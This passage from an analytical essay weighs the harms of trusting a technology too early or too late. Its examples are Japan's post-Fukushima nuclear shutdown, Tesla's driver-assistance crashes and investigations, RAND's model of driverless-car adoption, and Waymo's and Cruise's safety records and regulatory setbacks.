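The experiments above measured reactions within a single session, so they can't show how large that effect is. Surveys find that professionals neglect useful algorithms. In one cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used them for clinical predictions, but that figure doesn't show whether a past failure had put the others off. Companies and regulators can also end a service for everyone after a failure, whatever individual users think of it. Cruise, for example, withdrew its driverless cars after a 2023 crash in San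 Francisco.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Researchers have measured the harm of rejecting nuclear power after it failed. A tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and within 14 months the country had stopped producing nuclear power. Nuclear plants had supplied over 30% of its electricity. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

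*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014 to estimate how many people died because of the higher prices. Prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had barely used it. The government regulated household prices according to the companies' costs, so the researchers could treat these increases as independent of demand for electricity.

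They found that households used less electricity one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. The researchers then estimated how deaths varied with temperature, and found that cold weather was deadlier when electricity cost more. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices.

Neidell and colleagues cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people and a newspaper's estimate that the evacuation killed 1,232. The total, 1,362, is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they attribute to higher prices in 21 cities. The claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extrapolating from those cities, which have 28% of Japan's population. If the effect was the same everywhere, higher prices killed about 4,600 people nationwide, but people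 in smaller towns may be older or heat their homes differently.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) disputes this explanation. It found that the government's energy-saving campaigns increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Incentives other than price explained most of the fall in electricity use. The study estimated 7,710 early deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer, according to eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*, whereas Neidell and colleagues found the main effect in cold weather. Both studies conclude that using less electricity caused deaths, but if the campaigns were strongest where prices rose most, Neidell and colleagues' estimate of the price effect may include some of the campaigns' effect.

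Other omissions push the estimate in different directions. Oil prices peaked in 2012 for unrelated reasons, so the shutdown did not cause the whole price rise. But the estimate also leaves out air pollution from the replacement fuels, which Neidell and colleagues expect would add to the harm, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

A more basic objection is that the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it prevented, not with the accident's death toll, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone who had already died. To make up for 1,280 deaths, the shutdown would have had to prevent roughly one more accident as deadly as Fukushima within four years, and to make up for 4,600, more than three. That seems unlikely. Still, in 2011 nobody could be sure that the other reactors were free of similar weaknesses,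 so a short shutdown for inspection is easier to defend than one that lasted for years.

The shutdown is good evidence that rejecting a technology after a failure can kill many people, but weaker evidence that trusting it too early causes such a rejection. Neidell and colleagues measured the effects of the shutdown, so we can't tell from their study whether Japan would have reacted less strongly if people had been warier of nuclear power beforehand.

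### Complacency after long reliable service

Experience can also make people trust a system too much. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses and someone uses it five times a day, she will wait more than five years on average to see a failure. Checking the system will seem like a waste of time long before then.

When users check less, they can cancel out improvements in the system. Suppose a system makes an error in 1 of every 100 uses and its users catch 90% of the errors, so one error per 1,000 uses gets through. If the system becomes ten times as reliable and its users stop checking, one error per 1,000 uses still gets through. If they stop checking when it is only five times as reliable, twice as many errors get through as before, and a system that had passed its crossover point could fall behind the baseline again.

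There is better evidence outside the laboratory for complacency than for early failure leading to lasting distrust. The *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its crew hadn't noticed that the navigation had failed, and crash investigators have repeatedly found drivers who had stopped watching the road. These investigations establish that complacency can be deadly, but not how common it is, because nobody investigates the trips on which an inattentive crew or driver didn't have an accident.

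Freel and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people remained complacent, relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. Real users may react more like the military operators in Freel's study, whose trust fell most when a severe error followed a run of correct answers. If so, a rare failure after years of good service could make people distrust a system when it is safer than ever.

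## Driver assistance: drivers who stopped watching the road

When a partially automated car steers and controls its speed for long stretches without trouble, the driver can become complacent and let her attention drift. If the car then meets something it can't handle, she may have only a few seconds to notice and take over. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which drivers did other things at the wheel more often when using partial automation than when driving manually. They also looked away from the road more often and for longer. This may be partly because people switch the system on when the road is easy, and they might pay less attention there anyway.

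A driver-assistance system can make both attentive and distracted drivers safer and still cause net harm if it makes people distracted more often. In an invented example, attentive drivers have 10 crashes per 100 million miles without the system and 8 with it, while distracted drivers have 50 without it and 30 with it. People who are distracted for 10% of their miles have 14 crashes per 100 million miles without the system. With it, they would have about 10 if they were distracted no more often than before. But if they became distracted for more than 27% of their miles, they would crash more than they did without it.

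### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles while using it, according to Fortune (2024). When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for example because the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 were of three kinds:

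- In 211, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the Tesla left a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road.

Thirteen of the 211 collisions with something ahead were fatal, and they killed 14 people.

Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of those collisions. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those 59, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 82% of the 135 crashes for which investigators had records of the driver's actions, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on whether they were paying attention.

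NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers involved, given how much of the driving it did. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other companies' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do.

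This is strong evidence that overreliance killed people, but the figure of 14 deaths doesn't account for deaths that Autopilot may have prevented. NHTSA was looking for a defect, so it studied crashes and not the trips on which Autopilot braked for a driver who had looked away. It also didn't estimate how often the same drivers would have crashed without Autopilot. But the count may be too low, because Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

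### Doubts about the recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve driver warnings and make it clearer which features were on. NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether this remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the remedy and mentions concerns from early tests of updated cars. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that he "struggled to believe" much analysis lay behind the changes.

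The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, so 20 in just over four months might be an improvement. But the list may be incomplete, and it doesn't include how many miles the updated cars drove with Autopilot on.

### The Benavides verdict

In 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case about George McGee's crash, returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury still found the driver primarily responsible, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal.

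The victims' side argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that McGee was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), also written in support of Tesla, replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that such verdicts will lead companies to withhold features that would save lives.

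If the brief is right about withheld features, the verdict could cause the kind of harm that comes from trusting a technology too late. Whether it does depends on which features companies withhold, because some driver assistance prevents crashes and some may not. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update on the case is from July 2026.

### Full Self-Driving and surprised drivers

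Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles junctions and traffic lights as well as steering and speed, but the driver must still supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million cars with it. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involved cars going through red lights or moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. Some cars seem to have stopped at a red light and then driven through it. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted on the problem.

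Watching the road may not be enough to prevent these crashes. Some cars apparently moved towards oncoming traffic with little warning, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers had time to respond. If they didn't, the usual assumption that an attentive driver can correct the system's errors does not hold in those cases.

Another investigation covers crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that make it hard for the car's cameras to see. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car didn't detect that its view was poor, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to the stage required before it can seek a recall and widened it to 3.2 million cars,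 according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. A driver can sensibly trust the system less in glare, but she may not realise when light that doesn't bother her is impairing the cameras.

### Fatal crashes reported in 2026

Tesla reported 236 crashes involving driver assistance in July 2026, its highest monthly total and up from 135 in March. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, matched the federal reports to local news and found that four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. In one of these crashes, in Maryland, a rideshare Tesla turned left across a motorcycle's path, killing both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the car.

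Journalists reported other fatal crashes. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) described the death of an 82-year-old in New Jersey. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described an August crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla killed another driver. Police had reported only that the Tesla's driver lost control. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more.

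Tesla's records show that driver assistance was on in all these crashes, but not whether it caused them. Tesla redacts the crash description, the software version and whether the system was meant for that road. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports, although Lambert notes that its customers probably also drive the most miles with assistance on.

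A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that a driver-assistance system being on doesn't prove that overreliance caused a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla left the road and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car was driving itself. In July the NTSB reported that Full Self-Driving had been on, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 30, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The driver may have trusted the car too much, pressed the wrong pedal or done something else.

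### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

Elon Musk and other Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. A Tesla manager also told Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives. That figure was based on US data and the assumption that Teslas using Full Self-Driving replaced every vehicle.

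Two of the problems with such comparisons could account for most of a tenfold difference. First, Reuters found a mismatch between Tesla's airbag crashes and the broader category of national crashes they are compared with, which inflates the comparison about threefold by the Electrek estimate mentioned earlier. Second, road type can matter almost as much. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. An average driver who used only interstates would therefore look 2.6 times as safe as the average driver overall. Together, the two mismatches would make an ordinary driver look almost eight times as safe.

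The road-type correction should be smaller for Full Self-Driving, because people use it on city streets too. But the comparison also needs to account for the age of the cars, who drives them and when drivers switch the system on. The system may still be safer than a human driver. The Dutch vehicle regulator approved it in 2026, but Popa reports that the file behind that decision is sealed, so outsiders can't use it to check Tesla's claim.

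### Looking for a benefit in other cars

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have looked for a safety benefit from partial automation in other companies' cars. HLDI (2019) reported that Nissan's system was preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses. But HLDI's 2021 study of Nissan Rogues found no benefit beyond that of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

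Insurance claims include many car-park bumps that partial automation couldn't prevent. Cicchino, who works at IIHS, therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures. She compared Rogues that had partial automation with those that had only the matching crash-avoidance features.

| Crash type | Difference on freeways | Difference on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
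|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something about the cars or their owners other than partial automation probably explains why the cars equipped with it had fewer of these crashes. Their crash rate was about a quarter lower on freeways, but the difference was even larger on slow roads, where people seldom use the system. Better headlights are one possible explanation. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark.

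Adding partial automation to lane departure prevention in BMWs made no statistically significant difference to lane departures. Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and that people should think of it as a convenience.

These studies compare cars with and without the system, not miles driven with it on and off, so they can't rule out a large effect while it is on. In a trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average. Suppose BMW drivers used theirs for 10%. If it doubled the crash rate while it was on, their overall rate would rise by 10%, and if it halved the rate, their overall rate would fall by 5%. Cicchino's results for BMW were compatible with anything from a 32% fall to a 17% rise, so she could have missed either effect.

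The cars were also early designs, from 2013 to 2019. Systems like these can't reduce total crashes by much in any case, because only 6% of US police-reported crashes are rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates. A system that works on city streets could prevent or cause more crashes.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. Nissan Rogues with the feature and its collision warning had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than Rogues without them, and studies covering several carmakers have found similar reductions. Automatic braking works less well at high speeds and around motorcycles and trucks.

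Automatic braking works whether or not the driver trusts it, because she keeps driving and the feature acts only when she seems about to hit something. The 49% figure comes from crashes in ordinary use, so it already includes the effect of any drivers who pay less attention because they have the feature. It leaves out crashes in which a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, because Cicchino counted only the cars that hit another car. That risk would have to be large to cancel the benefit.

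New cars with partial automation usually have automatic braking too, so the fairest baseline is the same car with automatic braking on and the driver steering. Comparing partial automation with older cars gives it credit for preventing crashes that the braking prevents. A driver who distrusts both features may lose no safety by refusing the automatic steering, but she gives up a proven benefit if she turns off the automatic braking.

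### Cameras and lockouts

Carmakers can try to restore attention by pointing a camera at the driver's face and sounding a warning when she looks away. They can also lock her out of the system for a while if she ignores the warnings. Cicchino considers safeguards against inattention essential, but neither her study nor NHTSA's investigation measured how well cameras or lockouts work.

Cameras that monitor the driver should help in crashes like the 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, because a warning could have made the driver look up in time. They can't tell whether someone facing the road is thinking about it. Ford's BlueCruise has one, but neither driver braked or steered before the two fatal crashes in 2024. Those crashes show that cameras sometimes fail, but not how many crashes the cameras prevent. Researchers could measure that by comparing crashes per assisted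 mile before and after a company adds a camera or a lockout.

A lockout might annoy some drivers so much that they stop using partial automation. Current evidence suggests this would barely reduce safety, because they would be steering for themselves in a car that still has automatic braking.

### The net harm so far

Tesla's July reports include seven deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, seven people would die in about 640 million miles of ordinary driving. If Teslas drove further than that in July with assistance on, fewer people died per mile than on US roads in general. But a new car with automatic braking should do better than the national average. If its rate were half the average, Teslas would have had to drive about 1.3 billion assisted miles to match that rate. Companies don't have to report assisted mileage to NHTSA, and four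 fatal crashes in one month are too few to establish a rate.

We therefore don't know whether partial automation has prevented more deaths than it has caused. Tesla's figures don't show that its system is ten times safer than a human driver, nor does a list of fatal crashes show that it is more dangerous. The answer depends largely on how much extra distraction the system causes. A driver who would have looked at her phone anyway may be safer with the car steering, but the system may increase the danger if she looks at her phone only because the car is steering.

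For the older freeway systems, the possible safety gain is small because automatic braking already prevents many of the same crashes. Under the threshold rule, anyone who wants such a system for safety should therefore demand strong evidence that it works. Most people probably want it because it makes driving less tiring. That benefit goes to the driver, but some of the risk falls on people outside the car.

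## Driverless cars: what waiting costs

A driverless car doesn't depend on a human driver paying attention, so its crash record is a close measure of how safe it is in use. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can estimate how many more injuries a city has because it keeps the cars out. In 2017 there was too little driverless mileage for such an estimate, so researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, modelled the harm from waiting instead.

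### RAND's model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that estimates how many people would die on the roads each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions:

- how fast driving would grow without driverless cars
- how much safer ordinary cars become
- when driverless cars arrive, and how far and how fast they spread
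- whether they make people travel more
- how safe they are at first, and how quickly they improve
- whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought

Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict any of these things. It only calculates what would follow from them.

Researchers compared three policies in 500 scenarios. The policies allowed driverless cars for consumer use once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives than the other two in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. It could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

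RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of all driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 to allow the cars, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then take 30 years instead of 40 to reach 80% of driving, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

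Slow adoption can explain nearly all of this difference. Suppose the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80% and then stays there. By 2070, the early cars would have done the equivalent of 24 years of all US driving, and the late ones 12. For that reason alone, the early start would save about twice as many lives, close to RAND's ratio of 1.9. Only about 2 of the 24 years come before 2035, so the early cars' safety while they are still improving barely affects the total number of lives saved, unless they are far more dangerous than human drivers.

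The loss from waiting therefore depends on how quickly people would switch to a proven car. If they took 15 years instead of 30 to reach 80%, the late start would give the equivalent of 18 years of driving instead of 12, and much of the early start's advantage would disappear.

All three policies admit cars only after the crossover point, so the comparison covers shorter and longer periods of premature distrust but not the harm from admitting cars too early. A regulator aiming for "10% safer" could easily admit cars too early by mistake, because such a small improvement is hard to detect. Confirming a 10% lower death rate would take more than 20 billion miles by the method behind the 275-million-mile calculation, which Kalra also co-authored.

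Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between allowing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near perfection. Under the straight-line assumption, a halt of just over 15 years, starting soon after the 2020 launch, would be enough for the early start to save fewer lives by 2070 than waiting until 2040.

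RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had been a principal engineer on the Google project that became Waymo. RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced the work. The connection is a reason to check the model's assumptions, which anyone can do because its inputs are public. Waymo now cites the RAND research when it argues against waiting for perfect cars.

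### Improving without mass release

In RAND's scenarios, waiting caused few or no extra deaths only if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, because the software improves largely through driving on real roads and small test fleets add miles slowly.

Waymo became much safer than human drivers while its fleets were still small. After about 22 million driverless miles, it had 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Americans together drive that far in about four minutes. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 12 times as many miles and had 82% fewer injury crashes. The two figures aren't fully comparable because Waymo has added cities since the first figure, but most of the improvement clearly came before the service was large.

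Waymo's example seriously weakens the argument that companies must sell driverless cars to millions of people before the cars can become safe. Waymo used public roads throughout, along with simulation and closed courses, so its example doesn't show that a company could skip public roads. It also doesn't show that every company could do the same. Uber ended its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Keeping the fleet small helped in Uber's case too, because it limited how many people a bad system could hurt.

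The argument from slow adoption still holds, but looser rules might not have sped up adoption much. In March 2026 Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week, less than 0.01% of US driving. It had passed RAND's 10% standard by a wide margin two years earlier, and several cities already allowed its cars, but it still had to build the fleet and test it in each new place. If regulators had allowed small fleets but banned general sales until the cars were 75% safer, the ban would probably have led to few extra deaths so far, because no company seems to have had a safe driverless car ready to sell to millions of people.

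### Waymo's crash record

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. In September 2026 Waymo published its own analysis of 271 million miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

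The percentages are similar, but the number of injury crashes avoided per million miles is 3.1 in Waymo's analysis (3.77 − 0.67) and 1.2 in the IIHS study (1.49 − 0.28). Breaking the figures down by city helps to explain the difference.

| City | All reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes avoided per million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes avoided per million miles (Waymo) |
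|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Austin | 3% higher | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Atlanta | not studied | not studied | 5.6 |
| All | 68% lower | 1.2 | 3.1 |

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. With the same adjustment, the human rates in the IIHS study almost exactly match the ones Waymo uses for Phoenix and Los Angeles. For San Francisco, though, the adjusted IIHS rate is 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.7.

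Most of that gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because dense city streets have more crashes. But San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 avoided crashes, so the total depends heavily on this adjustment. With the lower San Francisco baseline, Waymo would have avoided about 440 injury crashes, which is still a 71% reduction.

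The Austin result means very little because Waymo had only two reportable crashes there in about half a million miles. Neither analysis covers freeways. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes had no one inside who could be hurt, but this can't explain most of the benefit. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo finds 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed. It also finds 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist.

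Waymo's cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They do less well in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo's car usually seems to be the one in front. In the IIHS data, it hit the other vehicle in only two of 15 reportable front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles. A driverless car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it, although it may make such crashes more likely if it brakes unexpectedly.

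### The cost of a year's delay

A city that keeps out a service like Waymo's has injury crashes that the service would have avoided. San Francisco illustrates the possible scale. Waymo had driven 29.9 million miles there by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 82.4 million a year later, an increase of more than 50 million.

Suppose a similar service in another city would drive 50 million miles a year, each replacing a mile driven by an average human driver. Using the IIHS figure of 1.2 injury crashes avoided per million miles, a year without the service would mean about 60 extra injury crashes. Using Waymo's figure of 3.1, it would mean about 155.

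A new service wouldn't reach that size immediately. If it grew steadily from nothing to 50 million miles a year over five years, it would drive only 5 million miles in its first year, and losing those miles would mean 6 to 16 extra injury crashes. But starting a year late would also make the service smaller in later years, until it reached full size. In total, the city would still lose 50 million driverless miles and have the full 60 to 155 extra crashes, unless the later start let the company expand faster.

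The estimate also depends on what people would otherwise have done. Some passengers would have walked or taken a train, and the cars drive some miles empty between passengers. The benefit would fall by about half if only 60% of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, and would disappear only if fewer than 20% did. It would also be smaller if the service mainly replaced professional drivers, who crash less often than average.

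### Why deaths are harder to estimate

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough in the areas where it operates to get a statistically significant result. It combines deaths with serious injuries, and finds 95% fewer crashes involving either than human drivers would have had, about three instead of about 58.

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate that would produce about six in 271 million miles. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so presumably no more than three were fatal. But if its cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. The IIHS study included no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weaker evidence because human drivers would have had only about one over the distance it covered.

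Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths. But driverless cars could also kill people through mistakes that human drivers seldom make, and reconstructing human crashes can't reveal those.

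Few deaths are at stake in any one city for now. If a driverless service drove 50 million miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would be involved in about one fatal crash a year. RAND's figure of hundreds of thousands of lives depends on driverless cars doing most of the country's driving.

### Cruise

In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise then failed to report the crash fully to the regulator, NHTSA, which later imposed a consent order on the company. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and Teoh and colleagues say the crash was enough to shut down its driverless programme.

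It isn't clear whether the shutdown caused net harm. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023, but IIHS didn't have the mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so we can't tell whether Cruise's cars had passed the crossover point.

Cruise's incomplete report did separate damage because regulators have to rely on companies for most of what they know about driverless crashes. They have good reason to demand more evidence from a company that withholds some. If Cruise had been open about the dragging, regulators could have judged the car's mistake separately from the company's honesty.

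Kalra's warning about a backlash came true for Cruise but not for the whole industry. Waymo's driverless mileage in the IIHS study rose from about 9 million miles in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. Mileage might have grown faster without the Cruise crash, but regulators and passengers evidently didn't treat all driverless cars as equally dangerous.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's problems on freeways began well before California banned its cars from them in November 2026. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, and after the second it also recalled 3,871 cars for a software fix. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

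Despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software again on 6 November, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day another Waymo drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

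On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to the freeways. It can still test there with a trained specialist in the car. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the nationwide pause afterwards was Waymo's second halt of the year.

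The ban seems reasonable, even though Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's safety figures don't cover freeways, so nobody has shown that its cars have passed the crossover point there. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, which limits the possible safety gain. A car that enters a construction zone at speed could also kill several workers. Under the threshold rule, the state should therefore be very confident that the cars are safe before it lets them back.

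The ban does have drawbacks, since a passenger who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead or take a longer route on city streets. But Waymo's cars can still drive on those streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong.

Waymo can update every car, a safety advantage that human drivers don't have. It installed its June fix on all its driverless cars within two weeks. But cars with the same software also tend to make the same mistake, as when seven of them entered closed lanes on one day. An average crash rate may give little warning of a fault that affects thousands of cars at once.

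### Recalls and harms that crash rates miss

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of the month. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo had completed the update for that problem on 6 November.

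Human drivers who ignore closures or hand signals aren't subject to recalls, so a recall doesn't show that a driverless car is worse than a human driver. Recalls are better evidence of whether a company can fix its mistakes, and Waymo's record is mixed. In December 2025 it recalled cars that had stopped for school buses but moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

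NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that a Waymo on a faster road might slow down, but not stop, for floodwater it couldn't safely cross. Crash statistics don't include dangerous behaviour like this until it causes a crash. It may happen many times before then, so regulators are right to investigate it early.

Driverless cars can also cause harm without hitting anything. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government. Waymo's cars have also stopped at junctions during a power cut, which could hold up emergency vehicles across a city.

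Waymo estimated in March 2026 that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. To cancel out that benefit, its cars would have to cause serious harm by delaying ambulances about as often, over and above the harm from delays that human drivers cause. Nothing suggests that this is happening, but no one publishes a count of such delays for driverless cars or human drivers. Fire and ambulance services could start recording them.

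### Cities that restrict driverless cars

New York City has kept Waymo out, and Minneapolis's council tried to require a person in every autonomous vehicle. Both cities have at least one good reason to want more evidence. Waymo says the cities in its analysis get little or no snow, so its figures can't show how well the cars would drive in a northern winter. That could justify keeping the cars off the road when it snows, but not all year.

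The safety benefit may also differ greatly between cities. Waymo estimates that its cars avoid 1.4 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6 in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers crash at such different rates in the two cities. A city considering a ban should therefore start with the crash rate of its own drivers, including taxi drivers if the service would mostly replace them.

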